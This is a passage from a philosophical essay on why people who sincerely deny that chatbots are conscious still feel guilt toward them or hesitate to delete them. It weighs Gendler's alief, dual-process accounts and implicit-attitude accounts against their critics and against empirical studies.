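# Denying that AI is conscious while responding as if it feels: alief, dual-process and implicit-attitude accounts

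## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Some people sincerely say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system feels nothing, yet sometimes respond to it as if it did. They apologise to a chatbot after snapping at it, or put off deleting it. Philosophers and psychologists first encountered this kind of split in other settings, such as fear on a safe glass floor and racial bias in people who sincerely reject racism. They offer three main explanations. The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, appeals to alief, her word for an automatic response that can conflict with belief. Dual-process theorists distinguish fast, automatic responses from slower, deliberate judgement. Social psychologists appeal to implicit attitudes, which are evaluations they infer from indirect signs, such as response speed, and which may differ from what a person reports.

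Maya, an invented user, works with a chatbot most days. When a friend asks about it, she says sincerely that it feels nothing. One evening the chatbot makes the same mistake for the third time, and she types something nasty. It replies mildly, and she feels guilty and apologizes. Some weeks later, while clearing out old conversations, she hesitates before deleting that one. If someone asked her at that moment, she would still say that the chatbot feels nothing.

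Maya's reactions conflict with her denial because they concern the chatbot itself. She feels guilty towards it, as if she had hurt it. If she were merely ashamed of losing her temper, as people sometimes are after slamming a door, her feeling would be consistent with her denial. She also hesitates over the deletion for the chatbot's sake, not because she might want the notes again.

The philosopher Uwe Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, raises the possibility of almost the same pattern, in which a user sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious yet feels guilty about "hurting" one with an insult. Real users come close to this. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The Fragility of AI Companionship*, interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. One participant, P20, knew that it was "just the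 algorithm at work" but reported tears anyway, and found this confusing. P20 is an imperfect match for Maya, because within a few sentences P20 moves from knowing that the chatbot's words are false to the weaker claim that they may not be real. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, when she felt that she no longer needed its support, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Her reaction resembles Maya's at the delete button, but hesitation alone is consistent with several states of mind, including a plain belief that the companion would suffer.

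### Consciousness, denial and belief

Consciousness here means subjective experience. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts a working definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel: a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A bat probably meets this definition, and a stone probably doesn't. An experience need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Peters points out that seeing a white wall, for example, can be neither.

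Maya denies that the chatbot has any experience, but her guilt fits the more specific claim that the insult hurt it. Her denial and her guilt conflict because something without experience can't be hurt. Someone who thought chatbots were conscious but incapable of suffering could insult one without guilt and still be consistent.

A sincere denial is a statement that an AI system is not conscious, made by someone who means it and does not wish to mislead or please the questioner. Philosophers disagree about what sincerity requires. Some, including John Searle, hold that nobody can sincerely assert a claim without believing it. If they are right, Maya's sincerity guarantees that she believes her chatbot feels nothing, and much of the puzzle disappears by definition. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* mentions a weaker requirement, that the speaker judge the claim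 to be true. This is the better starting point because it leaves open what Maya believes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard usage of "belief" as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. Philosophers have understood this attitude in two ways. On one view, which Gendler takes from the philosopher H. H. Price, a belief is a state that one can notice in oneself, a felt conviction. The nearest everyday word is "judgement", as when a question comes up and one settles on an answer. On the other view, a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways. A person who believes that the ice is thin tends to say so, skates warily, and would be surprised if it held a lorry.

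Usually nobody has to choose between these two notions, because judgement and disposition match. If Maya judges that the shop shuts at six, she also hurries at half past five. With the chatbot, her dispositions only partly match her judgement. She judges without hesitation that it feels nothing, yet she apologises to it and baulks at deleting it. But she also leaves it mid-conversation without a goodbye, and she would think it absurd to give up an evening to keep it company.

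A belief-discordant response is a feeling, impulse or act that fits the opposite of what the person sincerely says they believe. The adjective is Gendler's, and her opening example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim. Visitors who step onto it must believe that it will hold, or they would stay off it. But they see a drop of thousands of feet, and they feel fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler goes on to say what kind of mental state produces the fear, but a rival theorist can use the phrase "belief-discordant response" without accepting her answer.

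Discordance is a relation between a person's own states, so it does not depend on whether the denial is correct. If Maya's chatbot did have experiences, her denial would be false and her guilt might be apt, but she would still have the same inner conflict. This is helpful because the question of AI consciousness is unsettled. Seth argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but adds that he may be wrong. Iulia-Maria Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the question intractable for now, favours agnosticism, and recommends studying why people perceive consciousness in AI, which researchers can investigate.

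Schwitzgebel describes the same kind of mismatch in a case that doesn't involve AI. Kaipeng, persuaded by the Stoics, sincerely judges that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the prospect of pain. We can see this mismatch without deciding whether the Stoics were right. For the same reason, it would be premature to call Maya's guilt an illusion or a bias, since both words imply that her denial is accurate. Peters imagines the reverse case, in which a user sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but associates them with words such as "unaware" in a timed sorting task.

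Comșa mentions a "vague feeling that there is a mind behind the scenes". Such an impression that someone is there may be no more than how things seem, whereas Maya's state also makes her feel guilty and type an apology.

### People who resemble Maya

Gendler reaches her notion of discordance by asking whether her examples might be cases of deception, self-deception, doubt or forgetting, and rejecting each. Maya's case needs similar treatment, because an observer who saw only her apology and hesitation could explain them in several other ways.

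Someone who is unsure whether the chatbot feels anything may apologise just in case. Gendler distinguishes doubt from discordance by whether the person would be relieved to learn the truth. A viewer who shrieks at the slime in a horror film feels no relief afterwards that it stayed on the screen, because she never doubted that it would. An unsure user would be relieved to learn for certain that the chatbot had felt nothing, but Maya already thinks so. Several of the people whom Zhang and Xie interviewed sound unsure in this sense; P25, who had a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, kept wondering whether there was an intelligent being in the conversation or only a reflection of P25's own thoughts. A cautious user might also adopt the premise that chatbots are conscious, without judging it true, because wrongly ignoring a conscious being seems the worse mistake. Philosophers call this acceptance.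 Maya does not apologise on any such principle.

A liar also denies that the chatbot feels anything, but she believes that it does, so her guilt fits her belief and conflicts only with what she says. Some of Zhang and Xie's participants had a motive to lie, because they feared that other people would see their attachment as shameful or unhealthy. A milder kind of insincerity may be more common. Peters suggests that survey respondents sometimes call a chatbot conscious because they think that answer is expected, and a respondent who feared looking foolish could deny it for a similar reason.

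What someone really thinks can show in more than their answer to a direct question. Gendler's subjects endorse their beliefs when asked, and they would also bet on them and draw the right conclusions from them. Betting is a good test of beliefs about a glass floor, but it works badly for a chatbot because nobody knows how to settle the bet. The conclusions people draw are more useful. If Maya is sincere in denying that chatbots are conscious, her answers about whether the law should protect them from insults, or whether a company does wrong by switching one off, will follow from that denial.

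Playing along is a third state that can look like Maya's. A user treats the conversation as a story in which the chatbot has feelings, and apologises as a character in it would. Peters calls this attitude imaginative affirmation: the user treats the claim as true in imagination, often because this makes the exchange more enjoyable, and can believe the opposite at the same time. This resembles Maya's case, except that the player chooses the game and can drop it, whereas Maya feels guilty without choosing to, while she is trying to get some work done. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because people who choose to engage with a story can still cry at it without meaning to.

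A user might also type "sorry" from habit, as she would to a stranger she had bumped into, and habit is a serious rival explanation for the apology. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes politeness as something people carry over into conversations with AI, and cites a survey in which 67% of Americans were polite to it. But a habitual act can still be discordant. Gendler gives the example of borrowing cash because she had left her wallet at home, then rummaging in her bag for the wallet to put it in. Maya differs from the merely polite user because she felt guilty and then hesitated, which good manners don't require.

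The last of these people believes that the chatbot is conscious. She feels guilty because she thinks she hurt it, and she hesitates to delete the conversation because she thinks the deletion might matter to it. Her reactions need no special explanation. Her evening and Maya's could look identical from the outside, but the two would give different sincere answers if asked whether the chatbot is conscious.

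Forgetting and self-deception are easier to rule out. Maya can feel the guilt while consciously thinking "it feels nothing", so she has not forgotten what she thinks. Gendler describes a self-deceived person as reluctant to endorse the belief her behaviour conflicts with, but Maya readily endorses hers.

### Two questions about her

With the lookalikes excluded, the question is which of Maya's states guides her actions. The apology and the pause at the delete button seem to come from whatever produces her guilt. But her judgement presumably explains why she gives the chatbot tedious work at midnight and never asks whether it minds. Different states may guide different acts, since she types an apology in a second or two but can take as long as she likes to decide on a deletion.

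One can also ask which state, if either, is Maya's real view. In *Alief or belief?*, Miri Albahari (2013) asks whether we should match a person's beliefs to what she sincerely endorses or to what she does and feels. If we go by what she endorses, Maya believes that her chatbot feels nothing, and something other than belief causes her guilt. If we go by what she does and feels, she may not really believe her own denial. Schwitzgebel rejects this choice when the contrary responses are widespread enough, and holds that the person is then somewhere between believing and not believing.

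What guides Maya's behaviour and what she believes are separate questions, because a state can influence what someone does without being her opinion. A man with a fear of heights avoids balconies he knows are sound, and few people would say he thinks they are about to fall. Evidence about what guides Maya's behaviour is therefore relevant to what she believes but does not settle it.

### What the evidence can contribute

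We can use theory to work out what kind of state Maya's guilt might be and what we should expect if it is that kind. For instance, if her guilt comes from an automatic response that arguments don't affect, rehearsing her reasons for denying that AI is conscious should do little to reduce it. We would need data, not just theory, to know whether anyone responds as Maya does and how many people do.

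Experiments can show what causes the responses. A researcher can give some participants a chatbot that pleads and others one that does not, and compare how long each group takes to delete it. A difference would show that pleading affects the response. To show discordance, the researcher would also need to know what the participants believed, because those who hesitated might all think the chatbot was suffering.

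Indirect measures try to detect attitudes without asking people to report them. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that compares how quickly people pair two categories with two sets of words. Peters mentions faster responses linking chatbots with consciousness as one possible sign of an implicit attitude that conflicts with a sincere denial. He also notes that empirical studies of consciousness attribution to AI had relied exclusively on self-report, and so had measured only explicit attitudes. Even a clear result from such a test would need careful interpretation. Schwitzgebel says that a biased score on the racial version might cast doubt on the depth of someone's egalitarianism, but might not by itself justify calling the person racist. A quick pairing of "chatbot" with "feeling" is, if anything, harder to interpret, since it could come from years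 of films about robots with feelings.

Self-reports are indispensable because a sincere denial is something a person says, but they can be vague. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a forum about AI companions, quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." The user could mean that the companion is not conscious, but could as easily mean that he is not human or has no body. Someone could believe either of those things and still think he feels a great deal.

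A case like Maya's also requires the same person to deny that the chatbot is conscious and respond as if it feels. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of users deny that their chatbot is conscious, and another finds that 30% feel guilty after insulting it. From these figures alone, the share who do both could be anything from zero to 30%.

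## Alief: an automatic response that can conflict with belief

If Maya sincerely says that her chatbot feels nothing, her guilt must come from something other than that judgement. One candidate is what Gendler calls alief, a mental state with three linked parts: a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three together, and she may not notice. On the Skywalk, according to Gendler, the three parts are the appearance of a cliff, fear, and muscles preparing to retreat.

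Association links the parts of an alief, just as it can link the smell of a dentist's surgery to dread. A visitor's own experience, or that of her ancestors, has joined the drop, the danger and stepping back, and they tend to arise together without any reasoning. Her readiness to step back stops short of action, so she can brace to retreat and still walk forward. People also have dormant aliefs, which nothing is triggering at the moment. Someone who would recoil from vomit has that alief even while she reads the newspaper. Gendler calls her definition provisional, and allows that some aliefs may lack a feeling or a clear impulse to act.

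Several of her examples come from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In one, participants ate a square of good chocolate fudge, and the experimenters then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like a muffin and one like dog faeces. Participants knew the ingredients were identical but were very reluctant to eat the faeces-shaped piece. Gendler describes the content of their alief as "Filthy object! Contaminated! Stay away!" In other studies, participants balked at drinking juice after someone had stirred a sterilised cockroach in it, and threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked.

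Aliefs need not involve danger or disgust. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast feels a sudden urgency when it shows 9:45, even though she remembers that it is really 9:40. Aliefs can also agree with beliefs. A visitor who sees solid porch boards is automatically ready to walk across them, and she also believes that they will hold. Gendler suspects that alief guides a large share of everyday behaviour, and that we notice it mainly when it conflicts with belief. If so, Maya may have the same alief as a user who is convinced that the chatbot was hurt. That user's apology seems unremarkable only because it fits what she believes.

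### Why Gendler thinks alief is neither belief nor imagination

Gendler argues that these automatic responses aren't beliefs, because people give up a belief when they learn that it is false. A person who believes her keys are in the kitchen stops believing it when she finds that they aren't there. Rozin's participants recoiled from the fudge even though they knew throughout that it was fudge. If they had believed it was faeces, that knowledge should have ended the belief.

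H. H. Price used the term "half-belief" for cases like that of a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without a qualm when he would otherwise miss his train. Gendler doubts that people who feel afraid on the Skywalk half believe they are in danger. She imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm, which she can cross by a glass bridge. She would cross, as certain that the bridge was safe as if it were opaque, but she would still shudder. This is only a thought experiment, though anyone who has stood on a glass floor will probably find it plausible.

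Gendler also argues against imagination as the explanation, though it looks like a better candidate because people can imagine things they know to be false. Her main evidence comes from two more of Rozin's experiments. In the first, participants watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and chose which to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label, perhaps because they were imagining that it contained cyanide. In the follow-up, one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and showed a skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Participants were still reluctant to drink from the cup that the experimenter had sweetened from that bottle, though the effect was somewhat weaker.

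Gendler argues that to imagine that a bottle contains cyanide is to treat this as true in some way, if only within the imagined scene. The participants in the follow-up believed that the bottle contained no cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine that it contained none, yet they still hesitated. She concludes that the word "cyanide" must have set off their fear and avoidance even though they did not treat the presence of cyanide as true in any way.

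The claim about what they imagined is the weak step in the argument. A reader may have to picture poison, however briefly, to understand "not poison". Gendler considers this possibility but finds it far-fetched that a scene the person has already rejected could control her movements. But people often picture things against their will, and a nervous passenger who can't stop picturing a crash may grip the seat. Rozin's result doesn't rule out this kind of involuntary imagination.

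Gendler also has a more general argument about wording. Suppose a chemist believes that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to exactly the same substances. If she has this equivalence in mind when she imagines that a drink is safe to consume, she thereby imagines that it is not poison. Yet the word "poison" may make her uneasy when "safe" does not. Gendler calls alief *hyperopaque*, meaning that it can change when one expression is replaced with another that the person knows is equivalent. Association would explain this, since a word can have connections that its equivalent lacks.

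Alief also differs from imagination in that people can imagine almost anything at will but can't choose their aliefs. A visitor can decide whether to look down, but she can't decide whether looking down frightens her. There is also nothing inconsistent about believing that a floor is safe while imagining that it is cracking, but if someone believes the floor is safe and still shrinks from it, her response conflicts with her belief.

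In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett identifies another of Gendler's arguments, that alief is more primitive than belief or imagination and occurs in simpler creatures. Doggett notes that her main arguments are brief. Even a reader who accepts them learns little about the representation in an alief beyond what it is not.

### Maya's alief and how to test for it

The chatbot's mild reply to Maya reads as if it came from someone who is hurt but holding back. Her alief would combine a representation of someone she has just hurt, a feeling of guilt and an impulse to apologise. In Gendler's telegraphic style, the content might be: "That was unkind. They're hurt. Say sorry!" Her hesitation some weeks later probably involves a different alief, because the cue is different. This one combines a representation of getting rid of someone familiar, a feeling of reluctance and an impulse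 not to press the button.

Guilt fits the model less neatly than fear does. A sheer drop can frighten someone before she has thought about it, whereas guilt normally involves the thought that one has done something wrong. Gendler could answer that most people, as children, went through the same sequence thousands of times. They spoke harshly, the other person responded in a subdued way, and an adult insisted that they apologize. After enough repetitions, a subdued response might trigger guilt directly.

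If Gendler is right about Maya, the wording of the chatbot's reply should affect Maya even while her opinion of the chatbot stays fixed. "You're right, I'm sorry, I'll try harder" should make her feel guiltier than "Error acknowledged, revised output follows", although she attributes both to the same unfeeling program. She should also find it easier to delete the conversation from a list of file names than with its last few lines on the screen. Gendler admits that she might have to close her eyes to cross a glass bridge, which would remove the alief by removing its trigger. But a user who was unsure whether chatbots feel might also respond more to the warmer reply, because she took it as evidence that they do. To identify an alief, a researcher would therefore need to check that Maya's denial was equally firm after both replies.

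If Maya's guilt comes from an alief, argument should do little to reduce it, but Price's ladder example suggests a sharper test. Suppose a client insists that she delete the conversation by midnight to protect confidentiality. If she only half believes that the chatbot would mind, she should feel no guilt about deleting it, like the man with a train to catch, whereas if she has an alief, she should still feel some guilt even though she deletes it promptly.

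Practice should change an alief even when argument does not. Gendler says that a person who repeatedly does something she is reluctant to do may stop hesitating, because new associations replace the old ones. If Maya deleted her conversations every Friday, her hesitation should fade even if what she says about chatbots stays the same. Months of friendly exchanges might instead strengthen her hesitation.

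Research on racial bias provides evidence of this sort of change. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, describes a study in which Olson and Fazio showed White American participants a stream of images and words that included many pairings of Black people with positive material and White people with negative material. Participants didn't notice the pattern. Afterwards they no longer showed the usual delay in recognising positive words after seeing a Black face, and in a further experiment the effect was still present two days later. Their answers to questionnaires about race did not differ from those of a control group. So repeated experience can change an automatic response without changing stated opinions, as Gendler would expect.

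Nagel also sees a problem with Gendler's description of aliefs as unable to keep pace with changes in the world. An automatic response that shifts with recent experience does keep pace in a way, and may sometimes adjust before judgement does. Nagel's example is a card game in which two of the four decks lose money overall. In the original study, by Bechara and colleagues, players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from the bad ones, before they could report any difference between them. Other researchers dispute how little the players knew at that stage. But if the finding is even roughly right, calling Maya's guilt an alief doesn't show that it is mistaken.

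### Whether familiar states could do the job

Most of Gendler's critics accept her examples but question whether they call for a new kind of mental state. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of them. Some of Maya's apparent discordance could be explained this way. She might apologise because she believes she was rude and doesn't want to be a rude person, or hesitate because she believes deletion is permanent and dislikes permanent steps. These beliefs and desires are consistent with her denial that the chatbot is conscious, but they don't explain the main thing that needs explaining, her guilt *towards the chatbot*.

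Nagel suggests a version of the belief-and-desire account that comes closer. Some desires may be so strong and inflexible that the mere appearance of their object triggers them. Anything that looks like a drop might trigger the desire not to fall, and weaker desires, such as the wish for a pleasant walk, can't easily outweigh it. Maya might have a similarly inflexible desire not to hurt anyone, which is triggered by anything that sounds hurt. This version also fits how motivation usually works. A hungry animal goes after food that a full one ignores, which is hard to explain if a representation can drive action without desire.

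Gendler's best reply is the case in which she searched her bag for her wallet, knowing that it was at home. No desire, however inflexible, makes sense of the search unless she also believed that the wallet was in the bag. Kwong's claim concerns many of her cases but not all, so he could concede this one. The concession would do little damage to his position, because habit alone seems to explain the search. Gendler needs cases like Maya's, in which neither habit nor an ordinary desire is an obvious explanation.

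Someone could also accept everything Gendler says about the three parts and deny that they make up a single state. As Nagel points out, the parts seem to come in sequence: the sight of the drop produces anxiety, and the anxiety makes the visitor hesitate. It isn't obvious what we gain by naming that sequence. Doggett similarly asks whether an alief has any unity beyond the fact that its parts usually occur together. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that it is three states. She suggests that such bundles may even have come first, and that belief and desire developed out of them. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of confusion, but it is a hypothesis about how minds develop, and her examples don't test it.

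Spider phobia shows why the choice matters in practice. People with the phobia are as likely as anyone else to call it irrational, yet they will refuse a treat if a spider has touched its sealed wrapper, which looks like an ideal case for Gendler. Nagel cites work by de Jong and colleagues, who found no significant difference between phobic and other people on several indirect measures, including the IAT, though one would expect phobic people to have stronger automatic associations between spiders and bad things. De Jong's team concluded that the two groups differ in control, with people without the phobia overriding an automatic response that nearly everyone has. Gendler can accept this and say that everyone has the same alief, but she would then need to explain when people override it, and Nagel finds that she largely leaves this open. Similarly, if Maya apologises to the chatbot and her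 colleague never does, the difference may not lie in their aliefs.

Greg Currie and Anna Ichino think no single state explains all of Gendler's cases. They would explain some by belief and desire, others by perception or imagination, and perhaps a few by representations that belong to part of the mind's machinery rather than to the whole person. They also reject the argument from hyperopacity. Ichino (2015), in *Imagination in Thought and Action*, gives imagination an especially large role. She argues that superstitious acts come from imaginings, which can move people to act just as beliefs do. The states behind these acts can't be beliefs, she argues, because they ignore evidence and don't fit with the rest of what the person believes. On this approach, Maya involuntarily imagines that she has hurt the chatbot, and apologises as she would if she believed it.

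Gendler could defend a single state by arguing that her cases share a pattern. In each, a person is sure of one thing but responds as if another were true, and practice weakens that response but argument does not. If the glass floor, the fudge and the chatbot all fit this pattern, it would be odd to need a different explanation for each. But nobody has shown that they do. Fear on a glass floor might fade after a dozen crossings while guilt towards a chatbot persisted for years, which would favour Currie and Ichino's piecemeal approach.

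Perception is the most familiar case of a mental state that can persist despite what we know. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Cavedon-Taylor suggests that this kind of perception, rather than alief, may explain much or all of the experience of watching a magic trick. Similarly, the chatbot's reply might just sound hurt to Maya, whatever she believes. This would explain why she represents the reply as hurt, but not why hearing it that way makes her feel guilty.

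Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, doubts that theorists have made enough use of the kinds of belief they already recognise. These include explicit judgements and implicit beliefs, which guide action without the person actively considering them. Thompson argues that a clash between the two is not mysterious enough to justify a new category, and that anyone who adds one category will find equally good reasons to add many more. Maya doesn't fit this scheme well, though. On Thompson's account, a person can usually bring an implicit belief to mind and report it when the occasion calls for it, but Maya reports the opposite when someone asks her directly.

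### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The most serious objection concerns what an alief contains. Mandelbaum, in *Against Alief*, distinguishes two possibilities. If the content is propositional, it is a complete claim, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", which can be true or false and can serve as a premise in reasoning. If the content is merely associative, it is a string of ideas, such as *cyanide, danger, avoid*, and lacks the structure to be true or false. Gendler leaves both possibilities open, and Mandelbaum argues that each creates a problem for her account.

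If aliefs are propositional, then everything on Gendler's list of features is also true of ordinary beliefs, and "alief" would just be a new name for a kind of belief. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed also feels fear and gets ready to run. She can have the belief without being aware of it, and something she sees or thinks can trigger it. Mandelbaum adds that even a dull concept may carry a trace of feeling, which helps people choose quickly between, say, two coffee mugs, though he grants that the evidence for this is thin.

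Mandelbaum argues that if aliefs are merely associative, they can't explain what Rozin's participants did. Someone who merely associates *cyanide, danger, avoid* has no reason to avoid the bottle in particular. Mandelbaum contrasts this with a study in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, rather than friendlier to the cup. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that effect, but it still illustrates what a mere association would look like. Rozin's participants were wary of one particular bottle, so they must have represented *that bottle* as dangerous.

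Mandelbaum also argues that these states are used in reasoning. People will pay a great deal for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. An association between washing and unpleasantness can't explain this, because people generally like clean clothes. They seem to reason unconsciously that the garment holds some trace of the celebrity and that washing removes it. Only a propositional state can be used in such reasoning. Mandelbaum suspects that the state is an ordinary belief, though unconscious and irrational, and that people simply hold contradictory beliefs.

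The argument about the bottle is the easier of the two to answer. A dog that fears the vacuum cleaner avoids the vacuum cleaner and not the sofa, and few people would say it does so by reasoning. Perception already picks out an object and its location, and learned fear can attach to that object. Mandelbaum anticipates part of this reply, and objects that adding a picture of the bottle to the string would only produce one more separate item. But seeing a bottle as dangerous is not like having a picture of a bottle and then a thought of danger. The argument about the celebrity's clothing is harder to answer, because people's response to the clothing changes with what they know about laundry.

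Gendler's best option may be one that Mandelbaum himself proposes, which is to allow aliefs to have propositional content and distinguish them from beliefs by how they change. New evidence would change a belief, while only something like habit would change an alief. She would then need a case in which a person's beliefs change with the evidence but an alief with propositional content does not. Mandelbaum warns that beliefs often resist evidence too, and mentions doomsday cults whose members grew more confident after the predicted date had passed. So Maya's guilt could survive a good argument and still come from a belief.

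### Responding to sentences nobody has written before

Neither Gendler nor Mandelbaum discusses chatbots, but Mandelbaum's dilemma is more pressing for Maya than for Rozin's participants. People have had years to learn to fear a skull and crossbones, but a chatbot's reply is often a sentence that nobody has written before. If it writes, "I've let you down three times tonight, and I understand why you're fed up with me," Maya can't have any associations with that exact sentence. Associations with the individual words won't explain her guilt either, because "You've let me down three times tonight, and you understand why I'm fed up with you" uses almost the same words and would be more likely to annoy her. Her guilt depends on who let whom down, which she gets from the structure of the sentence.

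Maya's feeling also depends on the setting. If she had asked the chatbot to write a short story, and one character in it said the same thing to another, she would not feel that she had hurt anybody.

A defender of alief can reply that understanding a sentence is enough to trigger a response by association. A fluent reader can hardly help understanding a sentence in her own language, and she can understand it without believing it. Maya understands that the apparent speaker is blaming itself and putting up with her temper. She has been in that situation with people many times, and she associates the situation, rather than the sentence, with guilt and apology. This fits Gendler's definition, under which thoughts as well as perceptions can set off an alief.

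This reply makes Maya's response depend on a thought with the structure of a complete claim, roughly "I have hurt the one who wrote this", so Mandelbaum can ask again how having that thought differs from believing it. The defender has to say that Maya merely entertains the thought and doesn't reason from it. A case like the washed clothing could test this. The morning after the insult, someone tells Maya that the chatbot has kept no record of the conversation. If her guilt eases because nobody is left to hold the insult against her, she is apparently reasoning from the premise that she hurt someone. If her guilt doesn't change, association looks like the better explanation. Even a drop in guilt wouldn't prove that she believed the premise, since people also draw conclusions inside stories they know are invented.

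Comprehension also changes what Gendler should predict about wording. Suppose a notice beneath the chatbot's reply said, "No feelings were hurt, because this program has none." If single words set off the alief, the word "hurt" should make Maya feel worse, as "cyanide" apparently did on the bottle. If the meaning of the whole sentence sets it off, the notice should make her feel better or have no effect. Rozin's participants understood the word "not" and hesitated anyway, so understanding a denial doesn't cancel all the associations of its words. But they hesitated less than participants whose label simply said "cyanide", which suggests that the meaning had some influence too. If the same is true of Maya, association may explain why the thought of having hurt someone makes her feel guilty and moves her to apologize, but not how she came to have that thought about a chatbot.

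## Dual-process accounts and studies of other rejected beliefs

Gendler largely leaves open when people override an automatic response and when they give in to it. Dual-process theorists say more about this. They call the fast processes Type 1 or System 1 and the slow ones Type 2 or System 2. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), these theories began in research on reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. Similar theories became popular in the psychology of learning and in social psychology, which has the most rival labels for the two processes.

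### The corrective model

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people who hear this puzzle immediately think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, because a ten-cent ball would make the bat only 90 cents more expensive. In the standard model, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick advocated, a fast process produces the answer "ten cents" and a slow process may then check it. People who do the sum notice the mistake and change their answer, but people who are hurried, tired or uninterested don't check and keep the first answer. The psychologist Valerie Thompson (2018) and her colleagues point out that this explanation requires the fast process to finish first, so that its answer becomes the default and the slow process has to intervene to change it.

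Under the model, slow answers can still be wrong, since people can reason carefully to a false conclusion. So "correcting" an impression that a chatbot is hurt only means bringing it into line with what the person judges to be true.

On a dual-process account, Maya reads the chatbot's mild reply, and a fast process gives her the impression that she has hurt someone, along with guilt and an urge to say sorry. She is tired and wants to finish her work, so she doesn't check the impression before typing the apology. A minute later she remembers what she was talking to and feels a bit silly.

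That explanation is plausible for an act that takes two seconds. It fits Maya's guilt less well, because she feels guilty even while thinking "it feels nothing". A defender of the model could reply that she has corrected her judgement but the feeling hasn't faded yet, as someone can still be shaking after she realises that the figure in the hallway was a coat. But Maya's hesitation over deleting the conversation is harder to explain this way, because she can take as long as she likes and already has the relevant belief available.

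Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *You, Robot*, argue that people attribute mental states to robots through the same two processes they use for attributing mental states generally. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, describes their fast process as a "low road", which is automatic and specialised for this task, and their slow process as a "high road". A low road of this kind would help explain how Maya came to have the thought that she had hurt someone, which association left unexplained. But the conversation itself would have to trigger it, because her chatbot has no face and doesn't move.

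### Noticing the error and going along with it

Many people who knock on wood would say, even as they do it, that it has no effect. The corrective model doesn't easily explain this, because it treats noticing a mistake and correcting it as more or less one step. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, the psychologist Jane Risen (2015) separates the two, arguing that people can recognise in the moment that an intuition makes no sense and still act on it. She calls this *acquiescence*. In a newspaper article, *Believing What You Don't Believe*, Risen and Nussbaum (2015) write that the slow system is supposed to fix such errors but very often doesn't, even when people pause to reflect.

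An older experiment by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein illustrates the idea without involving superstition. Participants could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held one red bean out of ten, and the large bowl held more red beans but at slightly worse odds, such as eight out of a hundred. Many participants chose the large bowl, and some explained that they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. More thinking would not have helped these people find the error, because they already knew about it.

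On Risen's account, Maya reads the reply, feels guilty, thinks "this is silly, it's a program", and apologises anyway. Her slow process has identified the response as irrational but has not overridden it. Typing "sorry" takes no effort, while leaving it out would give her a nagging feeling for the next ten minutes. She can also tell herself that it is only this once. The same account explains her hesitation at the delete button, which the corrective model explained poorly. She knows that the chatbot won't mind if she deletes the conversation, but keeping it has no downside for her.

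Suppose the software holds Maya's apology for thirty seconds before sending it, and meanwhile asks her whether the chatbot can be hurt. She answers no. If the corrective model is right about her, she should now cancel the apology, because the question has made her do the checking that she skipped. If she is acquiescing, she may well let the apology be sent anyway. She should become less willing to do so as the price rises, for instance if each apology cost her a pound.

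Without a test like this, Risen's account is hard to refute because it can describe Maya as correcting her intuition if she withholds the apology and as acquiescing if she sends it. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence that she noticed the conflict before she acted, and her report a day later is poor evidence of that.

### Science that contradicts intuition

Both models assume that people can keep an intuition after they have rejected it. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with school science. If people who know that the Earth goes round the sun need extra time to judge a statement about it, this would suggest that they have kept the childhood idea that the sun goes round the Earth.

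In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students to judge 200 short statements as true or false, as fast as they could without losing accuracy. The statements came from ten fields, including astronomy, fractions and evolution. Half had the same answer under the childhood theory and the scientific one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", the answers differed. The students were less accurate and slower on these conflicting statements in all ten fields. The delay ranged from a tenth of a second for inheritance to six tenths for fractions, and was statistically significant in eight fields, or nine when only correct answers were counted. Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2012 journal article reports a larger version of the study, which had 150 students according to Scientific American.

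Shtulman and Valcarcel matched the two sets of statements for length and for the kind of relation they described, and half the statements in each set were true. So the delay can't come from longer sentences or a general tendency to answer "true". Familiarity is harder to rule out, because "Coral is alive" conflicts with a child's idea of living things but is also a less familiar fact than its paired statement, "Fish are alive".

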